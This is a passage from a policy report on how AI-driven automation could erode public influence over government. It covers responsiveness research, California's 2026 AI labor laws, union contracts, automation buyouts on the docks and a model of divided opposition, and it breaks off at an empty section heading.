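To test whether governments respond to the public, political scientists collect survey questions about proposed policy changes, note how much support each proposal had among people at different incomes, and check whether the government adopted it in the following years. If proposals that a group favors pass more often than ones it opposes, the group may have influence, but it is hard to separate that influence from that of other groups who wanted the same thing.

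*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known attempt to measure whose views influence policy. It covers 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002. Taken alone, the views of people on middle incomes predicted policy reasonably well, but they had almost no separate effect once Gilens and Page controlled for the views of the affluent (people at the 90th income percentile) and of organized interest groups. Proposals that four-fifths of the affluent supported passed about 45% of the time, compared with 18% for those that only one-fifth supported.

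The main challenge is that the two income groups usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, used the same data and found that the groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where majorities disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. The overlap also makes it hard to estimate each group's separate effect on policy. Gilens and Page can answer that getting what one wants because richer people also want it is luck, not influence. Both points seem sound. Middle-income Americans mostly got the policies they favored, but the data can't show that their opinions were the reason.

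Influence was therefore unequal long before AI, and the claim is that AI would cause a further loss. AI may also weaken the agreement between income groups. Employers and employees both benefit from good schools and reliable roads, partly because firms need healthy, educated workers who can get to work. If firms come to need far fewer workers, their owners will have one less reason to want what everyone else wants. This is an inference from the gradual disempowerment argument, and the survey data can't test it because they end in 2002. Warning signs would be affluent and middle-income people disagreeing on more questions, and middle-income people getting their way on fewer of them.

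Kulveit and colleagues describe other ways governments could become less responsive. Decisions that officials make with AI's help may become too complicated for citizens to criticize. Better surveillance could let a government predict protests and stop them before they put any pressure on it. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a chapter by Bertsou and colleagues on how AI can make public decisions harder to question, and one by Yardımcı that raises a similar concern about welfare, policing and immigration.

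*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI even if AI systems control much of the economy. People will probably keep the legal right, but the dispute over Gilens and Page is about people who all had the vote, and it is still unclear how much their opinions affected policy.

If governments become less responsive, voters may not notice, because governments often ignore the public for ordinary reasons and no single unpopular law proves a trend. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that governments also tend to overlook gradual decline. In its scenario, officials rush to help industries that visibly collapse while the slower loss of influence continues.

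### Jedlička's case against a smooth decline

The gradual disempowerment argument looks weaker if AI development stalls, or if societies refuse to use what it produces. In his August 2026 critique, Jedlička faults Kulveit and colleagues, along with several other writers, for assuming that technology will progress without interruption. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people may or may not walk through. He also doubts that disempowerment would be worldwide, since Europe's labor protections and China's state control may take AI in different directions from the United States. People might even act before advanced AI exists, in what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", a political upheaval driven by the expectation of such AI and strong enough to redirect or stop it.

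He is persuasive on timing and on differences between countries. His objection does less damage to the core argument, which depends on AI eventually replacing most human work but not on smooth progress. A ten-year interruption would delay the loss but might not prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't, which would pressure Europe to follow.

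Kulveit's essay *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, which predates Jedlička's paper, contains the best reply to the idea that society will correct itself. Kulveit grants that, taken separately, it is reasonable to trust the state to restrain the economy or culture to restrain the state. The problem arises if all three rely less on people at the same time.

Noticing the change may not be enough either. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave the example of aristocrats who could see a new source of wealth growing around them and still ended up with little of it. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats lost out to other people rather than to AI, but they had far more means of defending themselves than an ordinary voter has.

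Jedlička concedes that resistance could fail, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest begins. So the timing of resistance matters as much as whether it happens, and the people most likely to act early are those whose jobs are at risk.

### Journalists, civil servants and teachers

Some of those people do work that the rest of the public relies on for its influence. The Straits Times expects unions to resist the Dutch cuts. The unions would be protecting their members' jobs, but some of those jobs also allow a person to spot an unlawful instruction and object to it. People who depend on a benefits office therefore have a stake in the dispute too.

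Journalists are in a similar position. An official who wants to expose an abuse usually needs a reporter to check the story and publish it, so if reporters lose their jobs, the public can lose the benefit of leaks even while officials keep theirs. Russell and colleagues found AI-written text more often in smaller local newspapers, where one reporter may be the only one at council meetings. A newsroom union that defends that reporter's job also helps residents find out what the council is doing.

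The threat to teachers is mostly still to come. Kulveit and colleagues count education among the ways people deliberately guide their culture, and a school system that let AI choose and teach most lessons would give up part of that control. Teachers often have unions, and they deal regularly with parents, who have their own reasons to care who decides what children learn. Few other groups facing automation are already in contact with so many possible allies.

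Workers and the wider public are most likely to join forces over these losses, but their interests only partly overlap. A civil servant can keep a salary while spending the day approving decisions too quickly to question them. If a union bargained only over severance pay, the public would be left with nobody in the office to object to those decisions.

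## The view that protections won by a few groups can cover everyone

People who each lose a little influence may not need a campaign of their own if a group with more at stake wins a rule that covers them too. Union leaders hold this view most firmly. A campaign needs money, staff and people willing to sit through months of hearings, and unions already have all three. Unions also have a reason to ask for broad rules, because legislators find it easier to vote for a rule most people would like than for a favor to one trade. Once the rule exists, other groups can build on it and other states can copy it.

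The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) made this case in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of AI bills that the federation had backed. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, credited organized workers and argued that they had shown the rest of the country how to win. The head of the Massachusetts federation called on her state to act next. Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026) quotes an earlier letter to Newsom in which Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, called the bills "a floor" that would leave room for adjustment as the technology changed.

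The argument is compatible with unions acting only in their members' interest. If the members gain enough to make a campaign worthwhile, the union will run it, even though millions of other people benefit without contributing.

Protections won by a few groups could come to cover everyone in four main ways. Legislators can write a law that protects "every individual", even if most of the people who asked for it were singers. A group too small to win alone can gain public support by tying its demand to something that bothers nearly everyone. A union can win a contract term that other employers then adopt and a legislature eventually requires. Under sectoral bargaining, a single agreement sets terms for a whole industry, including workers who never joined the union.

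### California's package

California is the best test so far because unions there asked for so much at once. They pressed Governor Newsom to sign nine AI bills, and he signed seven (Johnson 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). He had vetoed several similar bills a year earlier. After those vetoes and before he signed the seven bills, union leaders from several states told him that his record on AI would affect their support if he ran for president. Few governors can be pressured this way, so the result may be harder to copy in other states than the federation suggests.

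Most of the people these laws protect can't enforce them. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session, only a law on children's companion chatbots gives injured people a new right to sue. The other AI and privacy bills leave enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general, so someone with a complaint depends on an official having the time and will to pursue it.

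### The right to reach a person

AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, shows how a union can recruit the public. District 9 of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which represents customer service staff, sponsored the bill. The union's allies argued mainly on behalf of customers. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), a coalition of unions describes hours lost on hold, calls that end without an answer and patients who can't reach a pharmacist. The committee's staff were sympathetic, and wrote of chatbots that "everybody hates them". They cited a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. An earlier committee had passed the bill 7–0. Consumers, one of Olson's forgotten groups, got a law in this case without having to organize.

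The law they got is weaker than its title. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide. During business hours, they must give California customers a simple way to ask for a human agent. They must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. After that, they must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. They also may not present a chatbot as a person.

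A company that doesn't want to staff its phones for busy periods can offer the appointment every time. It can also satisfy the good-faith duty by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to meet the deadlines, even if a particular customer waits longer. The agent may be a contractor and may work in any country. The law also doesn't require the agent to have any power to reverse the chatbot's decisions, so if the chatbot refuses a refund, the customer may reach a person who can't grant one.

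When Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) introduced the bill, he promised a live representative within five minutes and gave health care and utilities as examples of services where people badly need one. The final law exempts hospitals' communications about care, appointments and billing. It also exempts credit reporting agencies, and telephone and water services that comply with the state utility commission's rules. It doesn't cover services with a free option, so it doesn't help someone locked out of a free social media account. It applies only to private businesses, not government offices. Legislators also dropped an early draft's requirement that companies set up a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach an agent.

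Only a public prosecutor can bring a case. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A company at the $500 million threshold takes in $10,000 roughly every ten minutes. Penalties could add up if each ignored customer counted as a separate violation, but the statute doesn't specify how to count violations.

CWA says the law requires large businesses to "ensure timely access" to human agents, which is mostly accurate, though "ensure" is too strong for a duty to act in good faith. The California Federation of Labor Unions' summary, that businesses must provide a person within 15 minutes of a request, leaves out the appointment, the revenue threshold and the exemptions. CWA also expects the law to help protect its members' jobs. It may, if companies hire more agents to comply, but they could hire them in Manila, where the outsourcing industry was still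 growing in 2026. CWA supports a separate federal bill to keep call centers in the United States, which suggests it doesn't regard AB 1609 as enough.

Even so, AB 1609 is a general protection, because millions of people who have never heard of CWA can ask for an agent. It gives them a service but no say in how companies use AI. Business groups thought even this went too far. CalChamber (2026), the state chamber of commerce, warned that the bill would raise costs for consumers and might worsen service.

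### Rules for employers and hospitals

SB 947 covers nearly every employee in California, unionized or not. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must check the result against other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, and the employer can't use a result that the reviewer finds wrong or can't corroborate. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the personal data behind the decision (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). This broad coverage doesn't show whether such reviews change decisions.

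A fired worker can therefore find out that software was mainly responsible and complain to the state's labor commissioner. If the state brings a case over an unchecked decision and shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely mainly on the system or that it followed the rules. That helps, because the employer has the records. But the law mostly gives workers a right to an explanation. They can't sue under it, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Lost Coast Outpost reports that before the bill passed, it lost its coverage of contractors, the right to sue and an appeals process that would have let workers contest decisions.

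The law also does little for the young people whom firms never hired. Its duties to check and explain decisions begin when an employer disciplines or dismisses an employee, so they don't cover applicants whom software rejected. A union can waive the whole law in a contract that contains its own protection from management by algorithm. A strong union can therefore bargain for something better, while everyone else relies on the statute.

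AB 1979 gives health workers a more substantial say. Clinics and hospitals must take "reasonable steps" so that a licensed professional can still use independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. They also can't let AI perform a clinical task on its own if the law reserves that task for a licensed person. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. Patients benefit if a nurse notices that an AI recommendation is wrong, but they get no new way to challenge it themselves. Licensing boards are mostly responsible for enforcing the bill, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). One part of that text helps people who never see a nurse, because it extends the state's medical privacy law to companies that offer health chatbots.

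In March, the bill's original restriction would have banned AI from any activity requiring a licensed professional's judgment, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026). The final version lets AI advise as long as the professional remains free to disagree.

Newsom then vetoed AB 2575, a companion bill that would have protected health workers from retaliation for refusing to follow an AI recommendation. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* had presented the two bills together as protection for patients as well as health workers. Without AB 2575, a nurse who overrules the software must rely on more general laws against retaliation, and one who fears losing her job may not overrule it often.

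The two surveillance laws are simpler. AB 1883 bans employers from using AI-powered surveillance to infer workers' emotional states or collect data from their brains, and AB 1331 bans surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms. Both protect workers who don't belong to a union. Johnson quotes a Kaiser Permanente call handler, Nicolle Pillion, whose hoarse voice had caused trouble with software that scored her empathy. A ban can help someone like her more than a right to be consulted, because she doesn't have to argue with her employer each time. But a ban covers only practices that legislators have already thought of.

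### Layoffs, teachers and reporters

SB 951 adds to California's rules on advance notice of mass layoffs by requiring employers to disclose when AI is the cause. It doesn't let workers stop or delay a layoff. Its wider value is the information it produces, including a study of AI's effect on hiring by the state's employment department, which could help reveal the losses of people who were not dismissed. The disclosures depend on employers being honest about the cause, though, and a company that is automating while demand falls can plausibly blame demand.

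The two education laws come closest to occupational protection, meaning rules that reserve work for a particular trade. SB 928 prevents the California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be people. Faculty and teachers' unions sponsored them. The laws also benefit students and parents who want a human teacher, and they keep teachers in the school system who can object to what it asks them to teach. But as their supporters describe them, neither law gives students or parents a say over the software teachers use.

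The newsroom tax credit gives outlets a financial reason to employ reporters. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that outlets publishing original reporting will receive $20,000 for each of their first five full-time reporters, $15,000 for each additional one and $7,500 for part-timers. A newsroom with eight full-time reporters would get $145,000, and would lose $45,000 of that if it replaced three of them with AI. Matt Pearce, who campaigned for the law, told Merchant that it "literally changes the math of automation". The credit does make replacing reporters less profitable, but a publisher who could save $60,000 by replacing one would still save money after losing the credit. Readers benefit too if the credit keeps a reporter attending council meetings, even though they can't claim it themselves.

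The table puts the report's two questions to each law.

| Law | Who can use it or benefit | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1609, customer service | Customers of large companies; only prosecutors can sue | A service |
| SB 947, dismissal and discipline | Nearly all employees; the state enforces it | A human check and an explanation |
| AB 1979, clinical decisions | Licensed staff directly, patients indirectly; mostly licensing boards enforce it | A say for professionals |
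| SB 928 and AB 2148, teaching staff | University faculty and school staff, with students benefiting indirectly | Jobs, and some human judgment in teaching |
| AB 1883 and AB 1331, surveillance | Employees with or without a union | Freedom from certain practices |
| SB 951, layoff notice | Workers in mass layoffs, and anyone who uses the information | Information |
| Newsroom tax credit | Publishers directly, readers indirectly | Reporting jobs |

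The laws in six of the seven rows reach people outside the group that asked for them, and the teaching laws arguably do too. The view is right to that extent. But only AB 1979 protects an ongoing power to decide, and it gives that power to professionals. In *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), California Governor Newsom promised everyone "a voice in the decisions shaping their future". The measure on his list that comes closest to protecting a civic voice requires public comments at local government meetings to come from real people, not AI bots, and has little to do with work.

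### Did rights to challenge AI fare worse?

Newsom's vetoes could mean that politicians will limit what AI does but won't give workers power over it. Merchant lists two vetoed bills that fit this pattern. One was AB 2575, a bill for health workers who challenge AI. The other would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. With that notice, a union might be able to change a system before the contract is signed, instead of only complaining afterward.

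The pattern has exceptions. Newsom signed SB 951, which is about notice, and appears to have vetoed SB 903, which would have prevented AI from replacing mental health workers. Lost Coast Outpost named SB 903 and AB 2575 as the two undecided bills for health workers, and Johnson later reported that Newsom had vetoed two such bills. Leaving aside AB 1609 and the tax credit, Newsom vetoed two of the three bills mainly about notice or challenge and one of the seven mainly about limiting use. If the three vetoes had fallen at random among these ten bills, a split at least this lopsided would have happened about 18% of the time. Ten bills are too few to prove much, and SB 947 could go in either group because it also requires notice.

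Comparing SB 947 with its predecessor, SB 7, is more informative. SB 7 also required human involvement in firing and discipline, and Newsom vetoed it in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that he shared its sponsor's concerns but called the rules overly broad, and MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) highlights his objection to its notice requirement. SB 947, which he signed a year later, kept the human check but required notice only after a decision and had no right of appeal. Union pressure on him had grown by then, which could explain why he signed a bill at all, but not why the provisions removed were the ones that let workers challenge decisions.

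Employers can accept a ban on a practice that few of them depend on. A right to challenge would apply to any future decision they make, so they would fight it harder. If so, laws won this way will tend to cover many people while giving them little influence.

### Every individual's voice

Tennessee's ELVIS Act is an example of the first route, a right written for everyone. Musicians and record companies campaigned for it after AI tools began to imitate singers convincingly, and it took effect in July 2024. Tennessee already protected every person's name, photograph and likeness, mainly against use in advertising. The new law covered more kinds of use and added the voice, giving everyone the same property right in their voice as a country star. It also applies to companies that distribute tools made mainly for unauthorized imitation.

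The driver is much less likely than a star to use this right. The law lets her ask a court to stop an imitation, compensate her for her actual losses, and award her the imitator's profits. A star's voice has a market price, so those sums can be large, and a record company with an exclusive contract can sue on the artist's behalf. If someone used the driver's voice in an online advertisement that a court would value at $2,000, and a lawyer wanted $20,000 to take the case, she probably couldn't afford to enforce her right.

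Unlike most of California's new laws, the ELVIS Act gives people an enforceable say, because a person can refuse to let a company copy their voice. But the Act doesn't let a voice actor stop a company from replacing them with a synthetic voice that sounds like nobody in particular. An actor who needs work may also have to license their voice on poor terms.

The federal NO FAKES Act, which senators from both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar right across the United States. Under that version, a person could also send an online platform a notice to remove an unauthorized replica. For someone without much money, that may be worth more than the right to sue, because a notice costs almost nothing. False notices would cost just as little, so the provision's value would depend on how platforms handled mistakes and disputes. California's 2026 package updated the state's law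 on likeness and impersonation, so the protection is also spreading from state to state.

### From Hollywood contracts to general law

Hollywood's writers and actors won contract terms on AI by striking in 2023. Under the writers' contract, a studio can't count AI output as a writer's work or use it to reduce a writer's credit. It can't require a writer to use AI, and it must disclose when material it gives writers is AI-generated. The actors' contract requires consent and payment for digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's voice or appearance. Studios must also notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using a fully synthetic performer in place of a human.

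These terms gave the unions a continuing say, but only on productions their contracts covered. A novelist or an advertising copywriter could not invoke them. Both contracts ran only until mid-2026, so the unions had to bargain over AI again within three years, whereas a statute stays in force until repealed.

The actors' union had bargained for consent, and a weaker form of that protection did spread to people outside the union. In 2024, with the union as a sponsor, California passed AB 2602, which applies to contracts for personal or professional services. Under the law, a clause letting a company use a digital replica in place of work the person would have done is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a suitable union agreement. Someone who records fitness classes could rely on this just as a film actor could.

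Merchant also mentions a 2026 California law requiring companies to label AI-generated performers. The law helps actors, who hope audiences will prefer people, and gives viewers information they didn't have. The writers' rules are harder to extend because they involve definitions of credit and source material, which determine pay in screenwriting but mean little to most people who write for a living. A contract term seems to spread more easily when it protects something everyone has, such as a face or a voice, than when it depends on how one industry pays its workers.

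### Bargaining for a whole industry

A union contract in the United States usually covers everyone in the workplace or group of jobs that the union represents, including people who chose not to join. It does not cover workers outside that group. An employer that accepts limits on AI may lose business to a competitor without a union, which gives both the employer and its workers a reason to avoid costly terms.

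Sectoral bargaining deals with this by setting terms for every employer in an industry. In France, the government routinely extends agreements to companies that had no part in the negotiations, so contracts cover nearly all employees even though only about one in ten belongs to a union. If call centers had such an agreement on AI, a bank couldn't escape it by moving its calls from a unionized contractor to a non-union one in the same country, though it could still move them abroad.

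Of the four routes, an industry agreement offers the best chance of preserving influence at work, because the parties can renegotiate it when the technology changes. They could deal with whatever employers adopt in 2029, whereas a statute like AB 1883 bans the kinds of surveillance that worried people in 2026. But most workers would have that influence through representatives they didn't choose, and customers would usually have none.

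California has a limited version in fast food. A 2023 law created a council that can raise the industry's minimum wage and recommend standards for working conditions. The law covers workers at large chains whether or not they belong to a union. Employers and workers have four votes each on the council, and the governor appoints a member of the public with no ties to either side to cast the ninth.

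## The view that the hardest-hit groups will settle for themselves

A campaign for a general rule can end early if the campaigners accept a separate deal from the other side. The deal may be an automation buyout, which gives existing workers a payment or job guarantee if they accept automation, or a carve-out, an exemption that meets one group's demand and leaves the general rule unchanged for everyone else. Tobacco growers took a federal buyout in 2004, and some authors and publishers now take payment from AI companies for their texts.

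Both sides can have good reasons to make such a deal. In the invented example from the start of this report, a change in how firms use AI costs 100,000 workers $2 billion a year and the public $4 billion. If the change is worth $5 billion a year to the firms, it does more harm than good overall, and a general rule might stop it. But the firms could pay the workers the full $2 billion and still be $3 billion better off. They might pay less, because workers who think they have an even chance of winning could reasonably accept half. The public would still lose its $4 billion, and it would also lose the only ally that had staff, money and a reason to keep going.

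Union leaders can settle for their own members without being selfish or corrupt. Those members elect them and pay their salaries, and it is hard to ask members to turn down a good offer for the sake of strangers.

### A model of divided victims

In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) use a mathematical model to study why people who all stand to lose from AI don't unite. They distinguish current victims, such as illustrators who have lost work, from future victims, whose jobs AI has not yet affected.

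In the model, a movement that wants to stop AI from replacing people fights an opponent that wants no such limits. The movement has m parts, and the opponent has n parts and s times the movement's total strength. They fight one battle at a time. Each battle pushes the loser back by one part, and the conflict ends when one side has been pushed back through all of its parts. Splitting up makes each part weaker, so the odds against the movement in any single battle are x to 1, where x = sm/n. Its chance of winning the whole conflict is

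(1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n))

or m/(m+n) if x is exactly 1.

Suppose the opponent is four times as strong (s = 4) but has ten parts (n = 10), as a group of rival companies might. A united movement has m = 1, so x = 0.4 and its chance of winning is about 60%. If it splits in two, x rises to 0.8 and the chance falls to 39%. If it splits into five, x is 2 and the chance is 0.1%.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the opponent were also united, the united movement's chance would be 20% instead of 60%. If the two sides were equally strong, with the opponent still in ten parts, splitting the movement in two would raise its chance from 90% to 96%, because it could lose one part in a battle and still have the other in reserve. Unity is clearly best only against a much stronger opponent. Park and Tegmark think AI companies are that much stronger, given their funding and how steadily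 their systems improve.

Unity also costs each member something now, such as a donation or a day's pay, while the benefits of winning arrive year after year. Let c be the cost, b the yearly benefit, r the rate at which a member discounts the future, and g the increase in the chance of winning. The member refuses to join if

(b/c) × g / (e^r − 1) < 1.

Suppose a future victim would have to pay $1,000 to help unite the two halves of the movement, and would gain $1,000 a year from victory. Uniting raises the chance of winning by 21 percentage points. If she values a dollar next year at 95 cents today, with the same discount for each further year, the better chance is worth about $4,200 to her, so she joins. If she values next year's dollar at only 61 cents, the better chance is worth about $330, so she waits. People also hold back if they underestimate their own risk, or think the fight is already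 won or hopeless. Park and Tegmark give the example of digital artists who saw the flawed image generators of 2022 and decided not to worry yet.

The model is very simplified. It combines money, morale and public support into a single number for strength, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that any one member can block unity, whereas real coalitions often go ahead without everyone. The historical examples, including Napoleon's Italian campaign and the packaging industry's anti-litter advertisements, illustrate the idea but don't test it. Park and Tegmark call this support preliminary.

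The model also has no side payments, so the opponent can't buy anyone off. The closest equivalent is a member who expects to gain if AI wins and therefore works against unity. But a buyout is easy to add. If the current victims provide half of a united movement's strength and accept money to leave, the opponent becomes eight times as strong as the people who remain, and the movement's chance of winning drops from 60% to 22%.

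Impatience makes that buyout cheaper. If settling means giving up any benefit from a later victory, the patient member in the example should want at least $11,700 to abandon a fight with a 60% chance of success, while the impatient one should accept anything over about $925. People who have just lost their income and have rent to pay are likely to be impatient, so the group most motivated to fight, the hardest-hit, may also be the cheapest to buy out.

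### The West Coast docks in 1960

Dockworkers have made some of the best-documented bargains over automation. In the 1950s, work rules on the US West Coast limited many loads to 2,100 pounds and required more men in a ship's hold than most jobs needed. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes eight-man crews in which four worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards. The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had won these rules through repeated strikes, but its leaders concluded that they could not hold off machinery forever.

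In October 1960 the West Coast longshoremen sold most of their work rules. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change work methods, bring in labor-saving machines and stop hiring men they didn't need. In return, employers promised to add $5 million a year for five and a half years to a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The fund paid for retirement, death and disability benefits, and for a guarantee of weekly pay if the new methods reduced the available work.

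It covered "all present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks. The docks also relied on partly registered workers, known as B men, and on casual workers hired by the day. *B Men and Automation* (Weir, 1967), a fierce attack on the union's leaders, describes B men who paid dues but had no vote and did the dirtiest jobs deep in the hold. According to Weir, neither they nor men who joined the union after 1960 could share in the fund, although the cargo they moved helped pay for it. Eighty-two B men lost their jobs in 1963. Many B men were young and Black. The historian Sunny Lim describes a seventeen-year legal fight against both the union and the employers.

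Even the men the deal covered got less security than it seemed to offer. The pay guarantee was hardly needed at first because shipping boomed, partly due to the Vietnam War. Longshore hours rose from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966 (Keesling 1979, *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*). With $13 million left in the fund, the union voted to pay each full-time longshoreman $1,200. The 1966 contract then dropped the guarantee and raised the retirement bonus to $13,000. Hours fell to 19.7 million by 1970 and 12.0 million by 1977. Older men could retire with the larger bonus, but younger men lost the guarantee shortly before they needed it.

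They got a guarantee back only after striking for 134 days in 1971 and 1972. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974), the settlement guaranteed 36 hours of pay a week to eligible fully registered men and 18 hours to eligible B men. So later entrants did eventually get a guarantee, but it was half as large and came twelve years late. Employers also agreed to a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports, but a federal judge ruled the tax illegal in May 1972.

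Carlsson estimates that the industry saved about $200 million under the first contract, roughly seven times what it paid into the fund. Keesling puts the labor savings from 1960 to the late 1970s at nearly $4.1 billion. That figure assumes productivity would otherwise have stayed at its 1960 level, which is unlikely because containers were spreading anyway. But even a small fraction of it would be far more than the industry paid for the workers' consent.

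The public did benefit from cheaper shipping. Labor cost per ton fell by a third between 1960 and 1977, even though the hourly cost of labor almost quadrupled, and some of that saving presumably reached shoppers. Carlsson blames the agreement for San Francisco's loss of most of its port, but by his own account Oakland had more room for containers and better rail and road links, which suggests another cause. Neither city's residents were represented in the negotiations.

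More than a third of the longshoremen who voted on the 1960 deal opposed it. Eric Hoffer, a writer and longshoreman, objected that "This generation has no right to give away, or sell for money, conditions" handed down by earlier workers. The old rules gave longshoremen control over the pace of their work, which future longshoremen would have inherited, but only the men of 1960 were paid for giving it up. Hoffer's complaint applies to most buyouts.

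The union kept some say because it could take complaints about unsafe or excessive work to arbitration. But the men had to keep working in the meantime unless safety was genuinely at risk. If they stopped, employers could penalize them by withholding up to $13,650 a day from the workers' benefit fund.

### Newer bargains on the docks and in hotels

The East Coast's dockworkers belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), and have kept more control. They struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract the following February, with nearly 99% in favor, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that top pay would rise from $39 an hour to $63. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reported that the contract covers 24,000 workers at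 14 ports from Boston to Texas.

Until October 2030, the United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals, defined as "devoid of human interaction", and remotely operated cranes for moving containers between ship and shore. An employer that wants other new technology must notify the union before buying it, unless both sides agree that the change is minor and cuts no jobs or hours. The two sides then have 120 days to negotiate locally. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, and then an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can therefore delay a machine and bargain over its staffing, but an arbitrator could still approve it.

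Partial automation can continue under these terms. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a New Jersey terminal where cranes move partly by themselves and one worker can operate several by video. The contract requires at least one operator for each newly installed crane of this type, but only while the terminal serves ships and trucks at the same time. When it serves only ships, staffing depends on local bargaining.

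New workers do much better than they did in 1960. Someone who started in October 2026 earns $30 an hour, compared with $54 for an experienced colleague, but reaches the top rate after four years of at least 800 hours each. New workers also have the same protections against automation as experienced ones. People the ports never hire because of the cranes get nothing, as with the missing office jobs.

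The public has no part in the procedure. Only the union and the employers sit on the technology committee, and a terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for dockworkers. A Journal of Commerce analysis published on S&P Global estimated that the wage deal would add $4.95 billion to labor costs through 2030. If shippers passed all of it on, each American would pay about $15 over six years, which is too little for most people to notice or fight.

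The union's say has already proved limited. In August 2025 it sued over automated cranes at a terminal in Norfolk, Virginia. The judge acknowledged that the operator had installed them without consulting the union (World Port Development, 2026), but Virginia's ports still won, according to MGN. The state port authority had argued that the contract did not bind it because a separate company employed the dockworkers. A right to be consulted is worth much less if it does not bind the body that controls the port.

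Hotel workers in Las Vegas have a simpler kind of buyout. The five-year contracts that the Culinary Union negotiated with the big casino companies in 2023 promise workers who lose their jobs to technology $2,000 for each year of service, along with advance notice of the change. A cook with ten years of service would get $20,000. If employing that cook costs $60,000 a year, the hotel recovers the payment in four months, so the clause helps the worker after the loss but does little to prevent it. The hotel still decides whether to automate, and nobody hired later can claim anything for the lost job.

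### Exemptions from a federal ban on state AI laws

Legislators can make a similar offer without spending any money. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcement as part of a large budget bill, over objections from state officials, children's safety groups, musicians and others.

Senator Marsha Blackburn represents Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act the ban would have threatened. In late June she and Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main backer in the Senate, agreed on a compromise. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. State laws that regulated AI for other purposes, such as preventing unfair hiring, had no comparable exemption.

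The compromise lasted about a day. Even an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a company could have argued that almost any law that cost it money did so. Child safety advocates and other critics said the exemptions might protect very little. Blackburn withdrew her support, saying the ban could let technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

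This episode supports both views. Two groups with strong backing nearly got an exemption that would have left everyone else exposed, as the pessimistic view predicts. When Blackburn, their main negotiator, pulled out, state laws that protected other people survived as well. But she was open to a federal override if Congress first passed protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act, so a better offer to the same groups might have succeeded.

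Later proposals included more offers of this kind. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a federal law to override state AI rules, but barred officials from proposing to override state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or states' own purchase and use of AI. The White House's recommendations to Congress in March 2026 would let states keep applying their general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer protection, and would preserve local zoning of data centers. They also suggested a federal right against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness.

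Most of these exemptions match a group that had already fought for protection. Parents, performers and neighbors of data centers would all keep some protections. Employees who want a human check before software gets them fired would have no exemption, so a law written specifically about AI, like California's SB 947, would probably be at risk. Still, an exemption can protect many people. A child safety law covers every child in the state, including those whose parents never joined a campaign.

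### Groups that settle and keep fighting

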